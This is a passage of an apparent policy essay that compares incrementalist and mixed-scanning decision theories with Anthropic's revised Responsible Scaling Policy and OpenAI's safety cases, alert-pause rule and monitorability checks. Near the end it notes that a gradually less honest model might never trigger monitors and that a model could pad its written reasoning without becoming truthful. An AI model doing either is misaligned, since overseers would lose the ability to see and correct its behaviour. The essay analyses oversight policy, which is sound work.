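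Etzioni's approach suits the irreversible cases better than Lindblom's does. A developer could decide, for example, never to publish the weights of a model above a certain level of ability, since nobody can recall them once other people have copies. It could then adjust everything else as it learned more. Such a limit requires agreement on a few disastrous outcomes, not on a definition of alignment. People who disagree about what would count as solving alignment already agree that losing control would be a failure, though they may still disagree about where to set the limit.

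In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom replied to his critics that a government making many small changes in quick succession can transform a policy sooner than one that waits for a rare chance at major reform. He also argued that nobody can analyse a complex problem completely, so an official either chooses what to leave out or leaves things out by accident.

Lindblom's point about speed answers the charge of inertia, but moving quickly makes matters worse when effects are delayed. A company that makes a small change to its training method every week may be many changes past the turning point when the first bad results appear. Lindblom's other point is more persuasive, and it also applies to Etzioni. Etzioni's wide-angle camera misses things too, and somebody has to decide which parts of the picture to examine closely.

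### What two companies fix in advance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally combined rules with judgement. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company had decided in advance what would make it stop, but somebody would still have had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

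Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centres on a roadmap of goals for safety work and on regular risk reports, with sections on the reports' timing, contents, publication and external review. Anthropic has therefore fixed much of the procedure in advance, but a worrying report no longer leads automatically to a pause, so the company has more freedom to decide how to respond.

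Anthropic has also revised the policy often. The July 2026 version lists four updates since February. In one, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In April Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching several ambitious research projects, and it replaced this goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way.

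Launching a project is easy to verify but is weak evidence that anyone will be safer, so the new goals are probably an improvement. Anthropic worked out what to aim for partly by starting the work, a process Lindblom would have recognized. However, the freedom to revise goals while learning also lets a company change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic presents version 3.0 as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. A critic could say that Anthropic removed the pause because it might have cost the company too much. The list of revisions is consistent with either account, so it is important that someone outside the company can examine the reasons.

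OpenAI took a different approach in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case like those already used in aviation and nuclear power, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned.

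The requirement to write something down before continuing is fairly definite, but it doesn't settle how convincing the document has to be. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects its guidelines to change. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. This is Dror's objection in another form, since engineers can argue from past experience only if the next system is enough like the last. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, its staff must still use their judgement on the hardest question, which is whether the safeguards together are sufficient.

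OpenAI has a rule for alerts that nobody can judge in time. Help Net Security reports that automated systems monitor how models use tools and pass likely breaches of critical security boundaries to the company's staff. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, and the rule applies only to behaviour that raises an alert, which a model that gradually became less honest might never do.

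All of this depends on being able to see what a model is doing. OpenAI therefore tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its plan to cheat. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company wants the first check shared between developers to cover how easily a model can be monitored. This is worth measuring because people can't correct errors they don't see. But if developers have to pass such a test before they can build a more capable model, they will optimize for it. A model could then learn to write more about its reasoning without becoming more truthful about it.
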